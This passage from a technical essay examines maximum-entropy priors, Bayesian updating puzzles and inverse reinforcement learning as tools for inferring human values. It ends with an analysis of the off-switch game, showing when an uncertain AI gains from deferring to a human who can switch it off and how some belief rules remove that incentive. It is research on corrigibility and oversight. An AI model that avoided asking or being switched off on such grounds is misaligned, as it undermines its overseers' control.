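and the belief that maximizes it gives each possibility a probability proportional to M(x) exp(λf(x)). Plain entropy is the special case in which every item on the list has the same weight. If Mrs. Y gives her combined entry a weight of 2, she agrees with Mr. X.

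The privacy example has so far given equal weight to weak, moderate and strong concern. But suppose X counts two separate worries, one about who reads the person's messages and one about who sees their contacts. Weak concern then means neither worry, moderate concern means either one alone, and strong concern means both, which makes four combinations. If these four combinations have equal weight, instead of the three levels, the same average of 1.4 gives a different belief.

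| Equal weight on | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Best estimate, absolute error | Menu or question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three levels | 0.154 | 0.292 | 0.554 | 2 | Menu |
| The four combinations | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 1 | Question |

Both decisions change, although the assistant has learned nothing new about the person. A designer who is free to choose the weights can get any distribution on the line that gives all three levels some probability, because maximum entropy returns the reference measure unchanged if it already has the right average. Grünwald proves more generally that if nothing restricts the reference measure, maximum entropy gives a definite expected value only for quantities that the data already fix.

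Once the measure is fixed, describing the possibilities differently doesn't change the result, provided that the weights carry over to the new list. But Shore and Johnson's axioms only specify how an assistant should change a starting distribution in response to data, and someone still has to supply that distribution.

### Would another rule avoid the problem?

Halpern and Koller show that the difficulty is not limited to maximum entropy. They call a rule representation independent if its conclusions stay the same under every legitimate translation from one description to another. Any such rule that also ignores irrelevant information is essentially entailment, which accepts only what holds under every distribution that fits the data. They also prove that representation independence is incompatible with even a weak default assumption that unrelated things are independent. The axiomatic case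 for maximum entropy needs a default of that kind, so its defenders cannot also have representation independence.

This helps those who would keep the whole constraint set as the belief, since they use entailment to draw conclusions from it. But entailment is very weak. If we know only that at least 90 percent of birds fly, we can't conclude anything useful about red birds, because red birds are flightless in some distributions that fit the data.

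*Measure Selection* (2013) notes that maximum entropy does pass a more modest test, language independence, which requires that adding unrelated terms to the language does not change the earlier answers. The centre-of-mass rule, which averages all the distributions that fit the data, fails it. Suppose we know only that a person is at least 50 percent likely to care about privacy. Centre of mass gives 75 percent. If we add an unrelated question, such as whether the person drinks tea, it gives 69 percent. Maximum entropy gives 50 percent both times.

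As a compromise, Halpern and Koller require the answer to stay the same under only some translations. A designer might accept that it should stay the same when "colourful" is replaced with "red, blue or green", but see no reason why it should when "red" is replaced with "sparrow". Halpern and Koller use relative entropy to build rules that are stable under a chosen class of changes and still assume independence by default. Choosing that class is a substantive judgement, which fits their view that the choice of language carries a good deal of information.

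### Splitting an outcome

A person's utilities can change in the same way. When only a ranking is known, Abbas's rule puts equal steps between neighbouring outcomes. For example, someone might rank three settings for their calendar: visible to everyone (the worst), visible to colleagues, and private (the best). The middle setting gets a utility of 1/2. The software then adds a fourth setting, visible only to the person's manager, and they rank it between "colleagues" and "private". Each step shrinks to 1/3, so the utility of "colleagues" falls from 1/2 to 1/3, though the person's attitude to it has not changed. If they had ranked the new setting below "colleagues", that utility would have risen to 2/3.

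The number of settings on the list can reverse the assistant's choice. Suppose the private setting works only 40 percent of the time and otherwise exposes the calendar to everyone. With three settings on the list, the assistant should choose "colleagues", which is worth 0.5, over the private setting, which is worth 0.4. With four, "colleagues" is worth only 0.33, so the assistant should choose the private setting.

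A belief over many utility functions has the same defect. Under Abbas's uniform belief, the average utility of "colleagues" also falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the probability that its utility exceeds 1/2 falls from 50 to 25 percent.

The fall would be right if the new setting's utility were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Learning that it ranks above "colleagues" would then be evidence of a wide gap above "colleagues", and Bayes' rule would lower the average utility of "colleagues" from 1/2 to exactly 1/3. But software developers add fine distinctions where they have something to build, so the position of a new setting tells us little about what the user cares about.

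For money, the result depends on the choice of scale rather than the choice of list. When wealth is measured in dollars, Abbas's rule makes utility a straight line, which implies a neutral attitude to risk. A person whose wealth could be anywhere from $10,000 to $1 million would value an even chance of the two extremes at $505,000. If an analyst instead records wealth by its logarithm, as economists often do, the rule gives a straight line on that scale. The same gamble would then be worth $100,000, which implies an aversion to risk in dollars.

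### Even over routes or over turns

Ziebart and colleagues faced a similar choice in modelling drivers. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 begin together and fork later, while route 3 is separate from the start. Their maximum-entropy model spreads probability evenly over whole routes, so each gets a third. The action-based model they compared it with spreads probability evenly over the actions at each junction, so route 3 gets 50 percent at the first junction and routes 1 and 2 get 25 percent each after the fork. On the way back from B to A, the junctions come in a different order and the action-based probabilities change.

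Ziebart and colleagues consider this a flaw, known as label bias, in the action-based model. The model divides probability among the options at each junction, so routes with fewer forks get more of it. As a result, the best route may not be the most likely. If route 3 is worse than the others by half a unit of reward, the action-based model still gives it 38 percent and each of the better routes 31 percent. The maximum-entropy model gives it 23 percent and the others 38 percent each.

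The choice also affects what a learner infers about values. Suppose a driver takes route 3 on half of all trips and each of the other two on a quarter. Under the action-based model, the driver is indifferent among the routes, while under the maximum-entropy model, route 3 is worth 0.69 more than either of the others.

The maximum-entropy model counts whole routes, so it is unaffected by where roads fork, but its weakness is that it depends on how finely the map divides them. If the map lists a service lane beside route 3 as a separate route, there are four routes, and the two versions of route 3 together get half the probability instead of a third. The action-based model would give route 3 half either way, as long as the lane branches off after the first junction. Ziebart and colleagues had to choose which routes to count in Pittsburgh. They considered a fixed class of reasonably good routes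 rather than all possible ones, to save computing time and limit the number of routes that went in circles.

### Even over rewards or over policies

In their September 2025 paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli show that placing a uniform prior directly on rewards still involves counting. In one of their examples, retold here with rooms, a very patient person in a study can stay there or move permanently to the garden, where they can dig or rest. The reward for each of the four actions is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1.

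A policy has to say what the person would do in each room, so there are four policies, and an even spread over policies would give each a probability of 1/4. But the policy of staying in the study, and digging if in the garden, has a probability of only 1/6, because it is optimal only if staying beats digging and digging beats resting, which is one of six equally likely orderings. Leaving the study to dig has a probability of 1/3. Overall, the prior favours leaving by two to one because the garden has two activities and the study has one.

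The bias is more extreme in another of their examples, where the reward depends only on which of two rooms the person is in. Alternating between the rooms forever is optimal only if both are worth exactly the same, so this policy has a probability of zero. The bias averages out for optimal demonstrators if the environment is random, with every set of transition probabilities equally likely. But an assistant learns in one particular environment, and for noisy demonstrators the bias can remain even on average.

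Lazzati and Metelli replace the box with a set built around policies. They describe each reward function by the total future reward available from each situation and by how far each rejected action falls short of the best one. Their prior is uniform over the rewards for which these quantities stay within fixed limits. The same number of quantities can vary under every deterministic policy, and after a correction for how each policy stretches the scale, the set of rewards that make a policy optimal has the same volume for every such policy. A similar result holds for noisy demonstrators if no action's probability is too close to zero.

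To minimize the average shortfall, a system needs only the average of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid. Earlier methods estimated such averages by sampling, but this prior gives exact formulas. The values of situations are spread evenly above and below zero, so they average to zero, and each rejected action's shortfall averages to the midpoint of its range. After rescaling, this leaves the following rewards.

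| Model of the demonstrator | Average reward for an action |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 1 if the demonstrator takes it, 0 if not |
| Maximum causal entropy | Log of the probability with which the demonstrator takes it |
| Noisy choice at each step (the action-based model) | Log of that probability divided by the probability of the demonstrator's most frequent action there |

In situations that an optimal demonstrator never reaches, every action gets the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions. The two formulas for noisy demonstrators assume that the demonstrator reaches every situation. If a driver turns left at a junction 70 percent of the time and right otherwise, maximum causal entropy gives turning left a reward of −0.36 and turning right −1.20.

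### How neutrality became imitation

These formulas reward a system for doing what the demonstrator did. Lazzati and Metelli illustrated this on a ten-by-ten grid with four arrow actions and an action for staying put. In the new environment, each arrow moved the agent in the opposite direction, and in some runs certain squares were off limits. The resulting policies looked much like ones designed to match, as closely as possible, how often the expert took each action in each square. The main difference was that the centroid gave equal importance to every square the expert had visited, however rarely. By contrast, planning with an arbitrary reward that fit the demonstrations produced behaviour that had little relation to the expert's.

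The simulations did not include a true reward for the expert, so they show that the method imitates the expert but not that it gives people what they want. The imitation is also rather literal. The agent still earns a reward for pressing "right" in the squares where the expert did, even though pressing "right" now moves the agent left.

Lazzati and Metelli prove a stronger result for demonstrators who act optimally and for those who choose noisily at each step. If the demonstrator has covered every situation and the new environment adds no constraints, the policy that was optimal in the old environment is optimal under the centroid in every new one, even if actions have different effects there. For example, if someone turns left at a junction because it is the quick way home, a system using the centroid would still turn left after a change to the roads made that a long detour. They acknowledge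 that Fu, Luo and Levine had already found, for the maximum-causal-entropy formula, that the same reward can lead to errors in new environments.

Inverse reinforcement learning was supposed to recover the reasons behind behaviour, but an even spread over policies removes them. The values of situations cancel in the average, so the reward attaches to the action itself rather than to where the action leads.

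Suppose a system has seen the person stay in the study one day and dig in the garden another. Under the uniform prior on the box, staying has an average reward of 0.5, digging 0 and resting −0.5, so the system can infer that the person prefers the study. Under the new prior, staying and digging both get 1, so the system can no longer infer which room the person prefers.

The difference comes from how much the step of leaving can matter. The box prior limits the reward for that step to between −1 and 1, which is trivial to a patient person compared with all the time spent in a room afterwards, so staying must reflect a preference for the study. The new prior lets that one step matter as much as everything that follows, so staying may reflect only a dislike of leaving. Removing the box prior's bias therefore also removed its sensible assumption that walking through a door usually matters less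 to people than years spent on the other side.

The new prior can also stop being even when the environment changes. In one example, two actions both keep a person in the same room, and the prior makes them equally likely to be optimal. In the new environment, the second action moves the person to another room permanently. The probability that staying is optimal falls below one half, and it approaches one quarter as the limit on shortfalls is relaxed. A designer could rebuild the prior for the new environment, but then the system's belief about what people want would depend on which environment they were in.

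Lazzati and Metelli present their prior as a mathematical tool, not as a belief about anyone's values. They use it to find a policy that is less optimistic than one that trusts any reward that fits, and less conservative than one that guards against the worst such reward. This is reasonable when imitation is an acceptable result, but it means giving up the claim that the prior describes what a person probably wants.

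### Symmetry and reference priors

Jaynes knew that equal weights on an arbitrary list were not enough, and in his 1968 paper he proposed deriving the reference measure from symmetry. Before the assistant sees the driver's toll choices, for instance, it has no reason to prefer cents to euros or minutes to hours. The only density that keeps its form under every change of unit is proportional to 1/v, where v is the value of a minute. It also gives consistent answers when someone works in minutes per dollar. Restricted to the range from 20 to 50 cents, its average is 33 cents, so the assistant should pay $3.20 to save ten minutes.

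This is a good answer when the problem has the symmetry. Grünwald's example is a die, where we have no reason to distinguish between the six faces before seeing any data. Levels of concern have much less structure. The most obvious symmetry swaps weak and strong, and it requires only that these two have equal weight. The weights 1, 1, 1 and 1, 2, 1 both satisfy it, yet they led to opposite decisions about the menu.

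Reference priors, which the statistician José Bernardo introduced in 1979, are starting beliefs chosen so that the planned data are expected to provide the most information. Relabelling the unknown quantity, for example from cents per minute to minutes per dollar, no longer changes the belief. But the belief now depends on how the assistant plans to collect evidence.

Suppose an assistant asks a person four similar questions, and the person chooses the private option three times and then the public one. If the assistant had planned to ask exactly four questions, the reference prior gives an estimate of 70 percent for how often the person would choose privacy. If it had planned to continue until the first public choice, the estimate is 78 percent. The estimates differ even though the answers are identical and the assistant's plan is not evidence about the person's values. This is awkward in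 an account of what to believe about someone, though statisticians can defend it as a convention for reporting results.

### Letting the measurements or the decision choose

Grünwald proposes putting equal weights on the values of whatever the data measure, and using the result only for questions whose answers depend only on those values. In the privacy example, the data measure X, so the weights go on 0, 1 and 2. The resulting belief is (0.154, 0.292, 0.554), however finely anyone divides moderate concern. The assistant may use it to estimate how likely strong concern is, but not to judge which of the two worries a moderately concerned person has. For questions of the second kind, Grünwald recommends not using maximum entropy at all.

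The same advice applies to the three routes from A to B. Data that record only features all three routes share provide no basis for dividing probability among them, whether into equal thirds or into 50, 25 and 25 percent.

This removes much of the arbitrariness, because designers can no longer change the answer by renaming things, but the answer still depends on what they measure. If the assistant had recorded the two worries separately and found that each had a 70 percent probability, the average of X would again be 1.4, but maximum entropy would assign probabilities to the four combinations of worries, and moderate concern would have a 42 percent chance. Grünwald also distinguishes an answer that does not depend on the description from one that is guaranteed to be correct, and the 29 percent chance of moderate concern is still only a guess.

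Another option is to let the decision determine the description. Dividing moderate concern into two kinds does not change the menu's loss for either kind of person. The menu's worst-case expected loss is 0.6 on both lists, so an assistant that follows the worst-case rule asks the open question either way. For a forecast under log loss, a longer list does change the task, because the forecaster also has to predict which worry the person has. Grünwald compares this to a lottery that sells a new set of tickets without adjusting the prices. On this view, Mr. X and Mrs. Y are playing different games, so it isn't surprising that their best strategies differ.

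This helps less with worst-case rules over rewards, because they usually need limits on the rewards, and Lazzati and Metelli note that it is unclear what bias particular limits introduce. It doesn't help an assistant that must form a belief before it knows the decision. The assistant's designer can at least repeat the calculation with several reasonable lists. In the privacy example, the estimate of 1.4 under squared error is the same on every list, but the choice between the menu and the question depends on which list is used.

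## Whether an observed average can serve as a constraint

So far the assistant has treated the average of 1.4 as a fact that every acceptable belief must reproduce. In practice, it would get such a number from observations, for instance by rating a person's concern in ten conversations and averaging the ratings. Bayesians usually condition on an observation, which means multiplying each hypothesis's probability by how likely it made the observation, then rescaling. Maximum entropy instead turns the average into a constraint. The two procedures can give different answers, and critics have argued since 1971 that this counts against maximum entropy.

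### Averages from a small sample

One problem is that sample averages are inaccurate. If a person shows strong concern in each of the first three conversations, the average is 2, and the only distribution with that average gives strong concern a probability of 1, even though three conversations do not justify that certainty.

Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, met an extreme form of this problem when mapping where bird species live. For many species they had a hundred sightings or fewer, but very many features, such as whether the annual temperature at a place exceeds a given threshold. With a feature for every possible threshold, the constraints rule out any temperature missing from the sample. Sample averages almost never equal the true expectations, so the true distribution violates the constraints.

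A common remedy, which they analyse in detail, is to relax the constraints. The expected value of each feature fⱼ only has to lie within a margin βⱼ of its sample average. This is equivalent to choosing the weights λⱼ in the exponential form so as to minimize

average log loss on the sample + Σ βⱼ|λⱼ|.

The margin acts as a penalty on weight, so a feature gets weight only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. In the privacy example, a margin of 0.2 allows any average from 1.2 to 1.6. Entropy within that range is highest at 1.2, so the weight falls from 0.64 to 0.30 and the belief becomes (0.238, 0.323, 0.438). With a margin of 0.4 or more, the weight is zero and the belief is uniform. After the three conversations with strong concern, a margin of 0.5 would give strong concern a probability of 62 percent instead of 100 percent.

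Another version penalizes the squared mismatch instead of setting a fixed margin. *Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the problem then has a solution even when the averages are inexact, and that a designer can penalize mismatches more heavily for the more accurate averages.

Dudík and colleagues also prove a guarantee for features that range from 0 to 1. With n features and m observations, the fitted model's true log loss is very likely to exceed that of the best exponential model by no more than a constant times

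(total size of the best model's weights) × √(log n / m).

The number of features matters only through its logarithm. If the total weight stays the same, going from 22 features to 484 requires only twice as many observations for the same bound. A designer who worries about leaving out something people care about can therefore include many candidate features.

The guarantee assumes that the observations are a random sample. If the assistant rated only conversations that followed a data leak, its average would be too high, and a wider margin would not reliably correct it. Dudík and Schapire show in *Maximum Entropy Distribution Estimation with Generalized Regularization* that a designer who knows something about how the sample was selected can build that knowledge into the penalty.

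### A die with an announced mean

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published an objection in 1971 that applies even when the average is exact. They wrote about the energy levels of a physical system, but the objection also applies to a die. Someone who knows only that a die has six faces maximizes entropy by giving each face a probability of 1/6. If that person then learns that the die's mean is 4.5, maximum entropy gives faces 1 to 6 the probabilities 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. The total for faces 1 and 6 rises from a third to 40 percent, and the total for faces 3 and 4 falls from a third to 28 percent. A mean of 2.5 gives the same six probabilities in reverse order, so it changes these two totals in the same way.

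This happens with every possible announcement except one. If the probability of face i is rⁱ/Z, then

P(1) + P(6) − P(3) − P(4) = r(1 − r²)(1 − r³) / Z,

which is positive unless r is 1. In that case the difference is zero and the mean is 3.5.

Conditioning cannot behave this way. A person's current probability for a face must equal the average of the probabilities they would have after each possible announcement, weighted by how likely each announcement is. The two pairs are equally probable now, so the person cannot expect faces 1 and 6 to end up more probable than the other pair on average. Maximum entropy can therefore agree with conditioning only if the person was already certain that the mean was 3.5, which would be strange for someone who knows nothing about the die.

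The privacy example has the same feature. With no data, maximum entropy gives moderate concern a probability of one third, and constraining the average to any value other than 1 lowers that probability.

Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the paper "Jaynes's maximum entropy prescription and probability theory"*, replied that the result shows consistency with Bayes's theorem. They pointed out that the uniform distribution already has an expected value at the middle of the scale. On this view, "the mean is 3.5" describes a person's belief, and anyone with a uniform belief can calculate the mean and be certain of it. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, still saw "a difficulty verging on inconsistency". Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, rejected Hobson's defence of Jaynes.

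Jaynes, who was still debating the principle's critics in 1985, held that a constraint is a requirement on the probabilities, not an event. "The die lands on 5" is an event, so it has a prior probability and one can condition on it. A constraint such as "the expected value is 4.5" has no probability in the space of die faces, so there is nothing to average over and the objection does not apply.

This works if someone stipulates the constraint, but an assistant gets its averages by observing people. Before the ten conversations, it can sensibly ask whether the ratings are more likely to average 1.4 or 1.1, so the objection applies.

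To condition, the assistant needs a belief about how often the person's concern is weak, moderate or strong. Suppose it starts out treating every combination of frequencies as equally likely. If it then learns that the average over a very long record is 1.4, its belief is spread evenly along the line of distributions with that average. Its probabilities for the next conversation are the midpoint of that line, (0.15, 0.30, 0.55), which is very close to the maximum-entropy belief. But if the average is 1, conditioning raises the probability of moderate concern from one third to one half, while maximum entropy leaves it at one third. Such increases offset the decreases that other averages cause, so the probability still averages one third over all possible records. Conditioning also preserves the assistant's uncertainty about the frequencies. However, it requires an initial belief about them,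 and an even spread is again only one choice.

### Whether an old average still holds

Teddy Seidenfeld and Jos Uffink turned the conflict with conditioning into a general objection to maximum entropy. In 1996 Uffink argued that turning data into constraints requires a rule. Setting the expected value equal to the observed average is only one such rule, and whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning depends partly on which rule is used.

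Conditioning on new evidence and maximizing entropy again can give different results. Suppose the assistant holds the maximum-entropy belief (0.154, 0.292, 0.554) and then learns that the person's concern is not moderate. Conditioning gives (0.217, 0, 0.783), which raises the average to 1.57. Maximizing entropy again with both pieces of information gives (0.3, 0, 0.7), because the average must still be 1.4. If the assistant had instead learned that the concern was not strong, conditioning would give (0.345, 0.655, 0), but the maximum-entropy problem would have no solution, because the average could no longer exceed 1.

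The right answer depends on what the 1.4 means. If it summarizes how uncertain the assistant was earlier, there is no reason to keep it fixed when new evidence arrives. If it is the exact average for a large group of users, and the assistant learns that nobody in the group is moderate, the average still holds and (0.3, 0, 0.7) is the only possible answer.

Jon Williamson accepts that maximum entropy and conditioning can disagree, and when they do, he thinks conditioning is at fault. In his view, an agent should work out a new belief from all the evidence it now has rather than revise its old one. This is reasonable as long as the agent accurately tracks which constraints still hold, which is the hard part of the example.

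Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, argue that there is no conflict, because Bayes's rule is a special case of minimizing relative entropy. Let θ stand for a person's values and x for an observation. The assistant starts with a joint distribution over both. When it observes a particular X, this becomes the constraint that x equals X with probability 1. Of all the joint distributions that satisfy it, the closest to the old one leaves the probabilities of θ given x unchanged, so

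P_new(θ) = P_old(θ | X),

which is Bayes's rule. If the observation is blurred and fixes only new probabilities for x, the same calculation averages P_old(θ | x) over them. Philosophers know this as Jeffrey's rule. *The Inference Framework* (2022) also aims to unify the two methods, on the ground that Bayes's rule allows any prior but not any constraint.

The derivation shows that minimizing relative entropy is safe when the evidence is an observation that was already among the system's possibilities. It does not settle the dispute about the die, because there the evidence is an average and the space of possibilities contains only the die's faces.

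### A message about convenience

In 1981 Bas van Fraassen published a puzzle in which the new information is a conditional probability. Judy Benjamin, a soldier, is lost and thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two in friendly Blue territory and two in enemy Red territory. Before her radio fails, her own headquarters tells her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the area of Red's headquarters company. How likely is it now that she is in Blue territory?

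In a constructed version about values, a system assigns probability 1/2 to a person caring mainly about privacy and 1/4 to each of two forms of caring mainly about convenience: wanting to save time and wanting to avoid decisions. It then learns only that, if the person cares mainly about convenience, the probability that they want to save time is 3/4.

The message seems to say nothing about privacy, so the natural answer is to leave privacy at 1/2 and divide the rest into 3/8 and 1/8. When van Fraassen put the original puzzle to audiences, they overwhelmingly gave the equivalent answer. Minimizing relative entropy gives a different one. If c is the new probability of convenience, the relative entropy to the old belief is

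c log(c / 0.5) + (1 − c) log((1 − c) / 0.5) + 0.131c.

The last term is the penalty for dividing convenience 3 to 1 instead of evenly. It is proportional to c, so the system can reduce it by making convenience less probable. The whole sum is smallest at c = 0.467, which gives privacy a probability of 0.533.

Any uneven split has this effect, whichever form of convenience it favours. If the message had put the probability of wanting to save time at 0.9, the probability of wanting privacy would have risen to 0.591. Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, ask what Judy should do if she knows in advance that a message with uneven odds is coming. Every such message would raise her probability of being in Blue territory, so it seems she should raise it before hearing anything. Van Fraassen joked that the danger of being near the enemy's headquarters was causing Judy "to indulge in wishful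 thinking". In value learning, a system would make the same error if it grew more confident that people want privacy because it had read research that is only about convenience.

The best defence of the shift comes from an extreme case, which van Fraassen credits to Peter Williams. Suppose the message puts the probability of wanting to save time at 1. This seems to rule out wanting to avoid decisions, and conditioning on that raises the probability of privacy to 2/3. If a rule kept privacy at 1/2 for all other messages, its answer would jump at this point, whereas the relative-entropy answer rises smoothly to 2/3. Van Fraassen took this to refute the natural answer of 1/2 and later endorsed a family of rules that includes minimizing relative entropy.

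Grove and Halpern defend the natural answer by treating the message as a true report of what headquarters believes, not as an order to Judy to change her beliefs. Judy is unsure what headquarters believes, so she starts with a uniform distribution over its possible beliefs about the four areas. The message is an event in this larger space, so she can condition on it. Under this distribution, the odds headquarters assigns within Red territory are independent of the probability it assigns to Blue territory. If Judy trusts headquarters, her probability for Blue therefore stays at 1/2 whatever odds the message reports.

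In the extreme case, they take a reported probability of 1 to mean that headquarters is almost certain, which leaves the other area possible. This avoids the jump, but only if one reads the message as a rounded report of an opinion. They also assume that headquarters would always have sent a message of this form, and they acknowledge that whether a distribution over its beliefs is "uniform" depends on how one describes them.

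### How the system learned it

Grove and Halpern argue more generally that the wording of a message does not determine how to respond to it. Different kinds of evidence could lead the system to the same conclusion about convenience but have very different effects on privacy.

| Source of the 3/4 | Privacy | Saving time | Avoiding decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so the system minimizes relative entropy | 0.533 | 0.350 | 0.117 |
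| A trusted expert on people who want convenience | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Behaviour a third as likely if the person wants to avoid decisions as in either other case | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Behaviour three times as likely if the person wants to save time as in either other case | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 |

The last two rows are ordinary applications of Bayes's rule. Someone who carefully fills in a long settings page probably does not mind making decisions, which is evidence for both privacy and saving time. Someone who pays for faster delivery probably wants to save time, which is evidence against privacy. A system that kept only the figure of 3/4 could not distinguish these cases.

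The 0.533 is also correct for one kind of evidence. Suppose the system knows that exactly half of a population cares mainly about privacy and a quarter cares mainly about each of the two forms of convenience. It then learns that, in a large random sample, three quarters of those who want convenience want to save time. A split this uneven is more likely by chance if few people in the sample want convenience, so the most probable share of the sample that cares mainly about privacy is 53.3 percent. In practice, such an uneven split in a large sample would be a reason to doubt the population figures.

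### When relative entropy agrees with conditioning

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern investigate when a system can get the right answer without modelling where its information came from. They count an answer as right if it matches the result of conditioning in a larger space that includes every message the system might have received, and they find that even ordinary conditioning in the original space often fails this test.

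Suppose the three levels of privacy concern are equally likely, and a friend of the person, asked to name one extreme that does not apply, tells the assistant "not weak". The friend had to say this if the concern is strong, but could have said "not strong" if it is moderate. If the friend chooses at random in the moderate case, strong concern has a probability of two thirds, rather than the one half that comes from simply ruling out weak concern. This is a form of the Monty Hall puzzle. Simply ruling out weak concern gives the right answer only if the friend was equally likely to say "not weak" under both remaining possibilities. Grünwald and Halpern show that this condition is guaranteed to hold only when no two messages are compatible with the same possibility.

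The results for minimizing relative entropy are worse. Suppose the system might receive either of two messages, each giving a probability that a person cares about privacy and a probability that they care about punctuality. A person can care about both, one or neither. Grünwald and Halpern prove that minimizing relative entropy cannot match conditioning for both messages unless, in each message, updating on one of the stated probabilities already produces the other. If the numbers are chosen at random, the probability of meeting this condition is zero. In the conference version of their paper, they show that allowing more than two messages rarely helps. Seidenfeld had already proved a similar result for messages like Judy Benjamin's.

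They do find, as an important exception, that the two methods nearly agree when the information is an average over many observations. Suppose a person's concern varies independently from message to message, with each level equally likely. The assistant learns that the average is 1.4 and has to work out the probability of each level for one of those messages.

| Messages averaged | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
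|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.533 |
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.309 | 0.545 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.154 | 0.292 | 0.554 |

Ten messages are enough for a close match. This is Jaynes's counting argument applied to updating, and it has the same limits. The assistant has to know the odds for each message in advance, whereas a system learning someone's values is trying to find them out. The match also applies only to messages already in the sample. If the assistant knew that the three levels were equally likely and independent, it should still give each a probability of one third for the next message.

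As Grünwald and Dawid acknowledge, changing the loss function does not remove the conflict with conditioning. For the Brier score, squared distance takes the place of relative entropy. Under the closest belief that fits the message about convenience, privacy then has probability 0.538, slightly above the 0.533 from relative entropy.

### A stream of mixed feedback

A system that learns human values over time receives averages, choices, corrections and direct statements in no fixed order. Giffin (2009), in *Maximum Entropy*, extends the derivation of Bayes's rule so that a system can process observations and expected values together. Processing them one at a time may give a different result, so the order can still matter.

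Suppose the assistant starts with a uniform belief about a person's concern for privacy. It learns that the average is 1.4, and it observes something that is three times as likely if the concern is moderate as if it is weak or strong.

| Procedure | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impose the average, then condition | 0.097 | 0.553 | 0.350 | 1.25 |
| Condition, then impose the average | 0.057 | 0.485 | 0.457 | 1.40 |

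The probability that forwarding a message unasked would wrong the person is 35 percent if the average describes only what the assistant believed before the observation, and 46 percent if the average must still hold afterward and the two are processed together. The assistant cannot choose between these answers using the numbers alone, so it should record where each average came from and whether it still applies.

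It also needs a model of when people give feedback. If someone corrects the assistant only after a serious mistake, a week without corrections is weak evidence that the assistant is doing well. For one person's choices and corrections, the designer can usually write down how likely each response would be under different values, then condition on the observed response. A survey average is better treated as evidence about how common those values are in a population, with a margin for sampling error.

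Modelling the source of every message may not be feasible. Grünwald and Halpern point out that 100 yes-or-no facts have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and that a system may not know which messages are possible until one arrives. They suggest that ignoring the extra information often works better than applying any of these update rules mechanically. A system that doesn't know where the message about convenience came from could leave the probability of privacy at 1/2 and use the 3/4 only when it has to choose between saving the person time and sparing them a decision.

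## Whether less committed beliefs make a system ask or defer

Some researchers hope that uncertainty about values will lead AI systems to check with people and accept being switched off. Uncertainty can give a system a reason to ask, as when an assistant that doesn't know how much someone values privacy asks before it forwards a message. But entropy is a poor measure of how strong that reason is. This weakens a safety argument for maximum entropy, which holds that a system that assumes less about people should have more reason to consult them, even if its probabilities are inaccurate.

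### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an act without knowing U, the act's value to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the act and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to benefit the person, and a rational person allows the act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative.

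Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. Without deferring, the robot's best option is to act if U is positive on average and otherwise switch itself off, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant could book Alice an expensive hotel, whose value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking immediately is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice has a 60 percent chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

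The robot gains from waiting only if the person's decision depends on U. If it expected people to press the switch at random, it would gain nothing by waiting.

When the overseer is rational and asking has no downside, deferring does at least as well as the other options whatever U is, so the robot can defer whether it maximizes entropy, keeps a set of beliefs or guards against the worst case. The choice of belief matters when asking has a downside.

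### Entropy and the value of asking

Three constructed beliefs about U all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Belief about U | Gain from asking | Gain minus a cost of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| +1 or −1, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0 with probability 99 percent, otherwise +10 or −10, equally likely | 0.05 | −0.40 |

The normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with this mean and standard deviation, but only a system whose belief is the even bet would accept a loss of 0.45 to ask. When the mean is 0, the gain from asking is half the average absolute value of U. That average cannot exceed the standard deviation, and the even bet reaches this limit, so no belief with the same mean and standard deviation makes asking more valuable.

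The same thing happens in the privacy example. Suppose forwarding a message is worth 1 if the person's concern is weak or moderate and −1 if it is strong, and asking subtracts 0.45. Under the maximum-entropy belief, strong concern has a probability of 0.554, so an assistant that can't ask should leave the message unsent. The answer would add 0.446, slightly less than asking subtracts, so the assistant doesn't ask. Under the belief (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), which has lower entropy, the answer would add 0.5, so the assistant asks.

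The gain from asking equals the lowest expected regret the system can achieve without asking. It is therefore a generalized entropy with regret as the loss, and it depends on the decision the system faces. Shannon entropy also includes uncertainty that could not affect the decision, such as whether a person who would allow forwarding has weak or moderate concern.

Worst-case rules do not reliably favour asking either. Leaving the message unsent is always worth 0, while asking could be worth −0.15 on average after subtracting the penalty for asking, because the probability of strong concern could be as high as 0.7. An assistant that minimizes worst-case expected loss therefore leaves the message unsent and doesn't ask. One that minimizes worst-case expected regret asks, because its regret is then 0.45, compared with up to 0.6 for leaving the message unsent and 0.7 for forwarding it. In the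 earlier choice between a menu and a question, the first rule led to asking and the second did not.

### Caution when nobody can answer

A system may also have to act when there is nobody to ask. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, not as its definition. They assume that

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour the stated reward produces in training),

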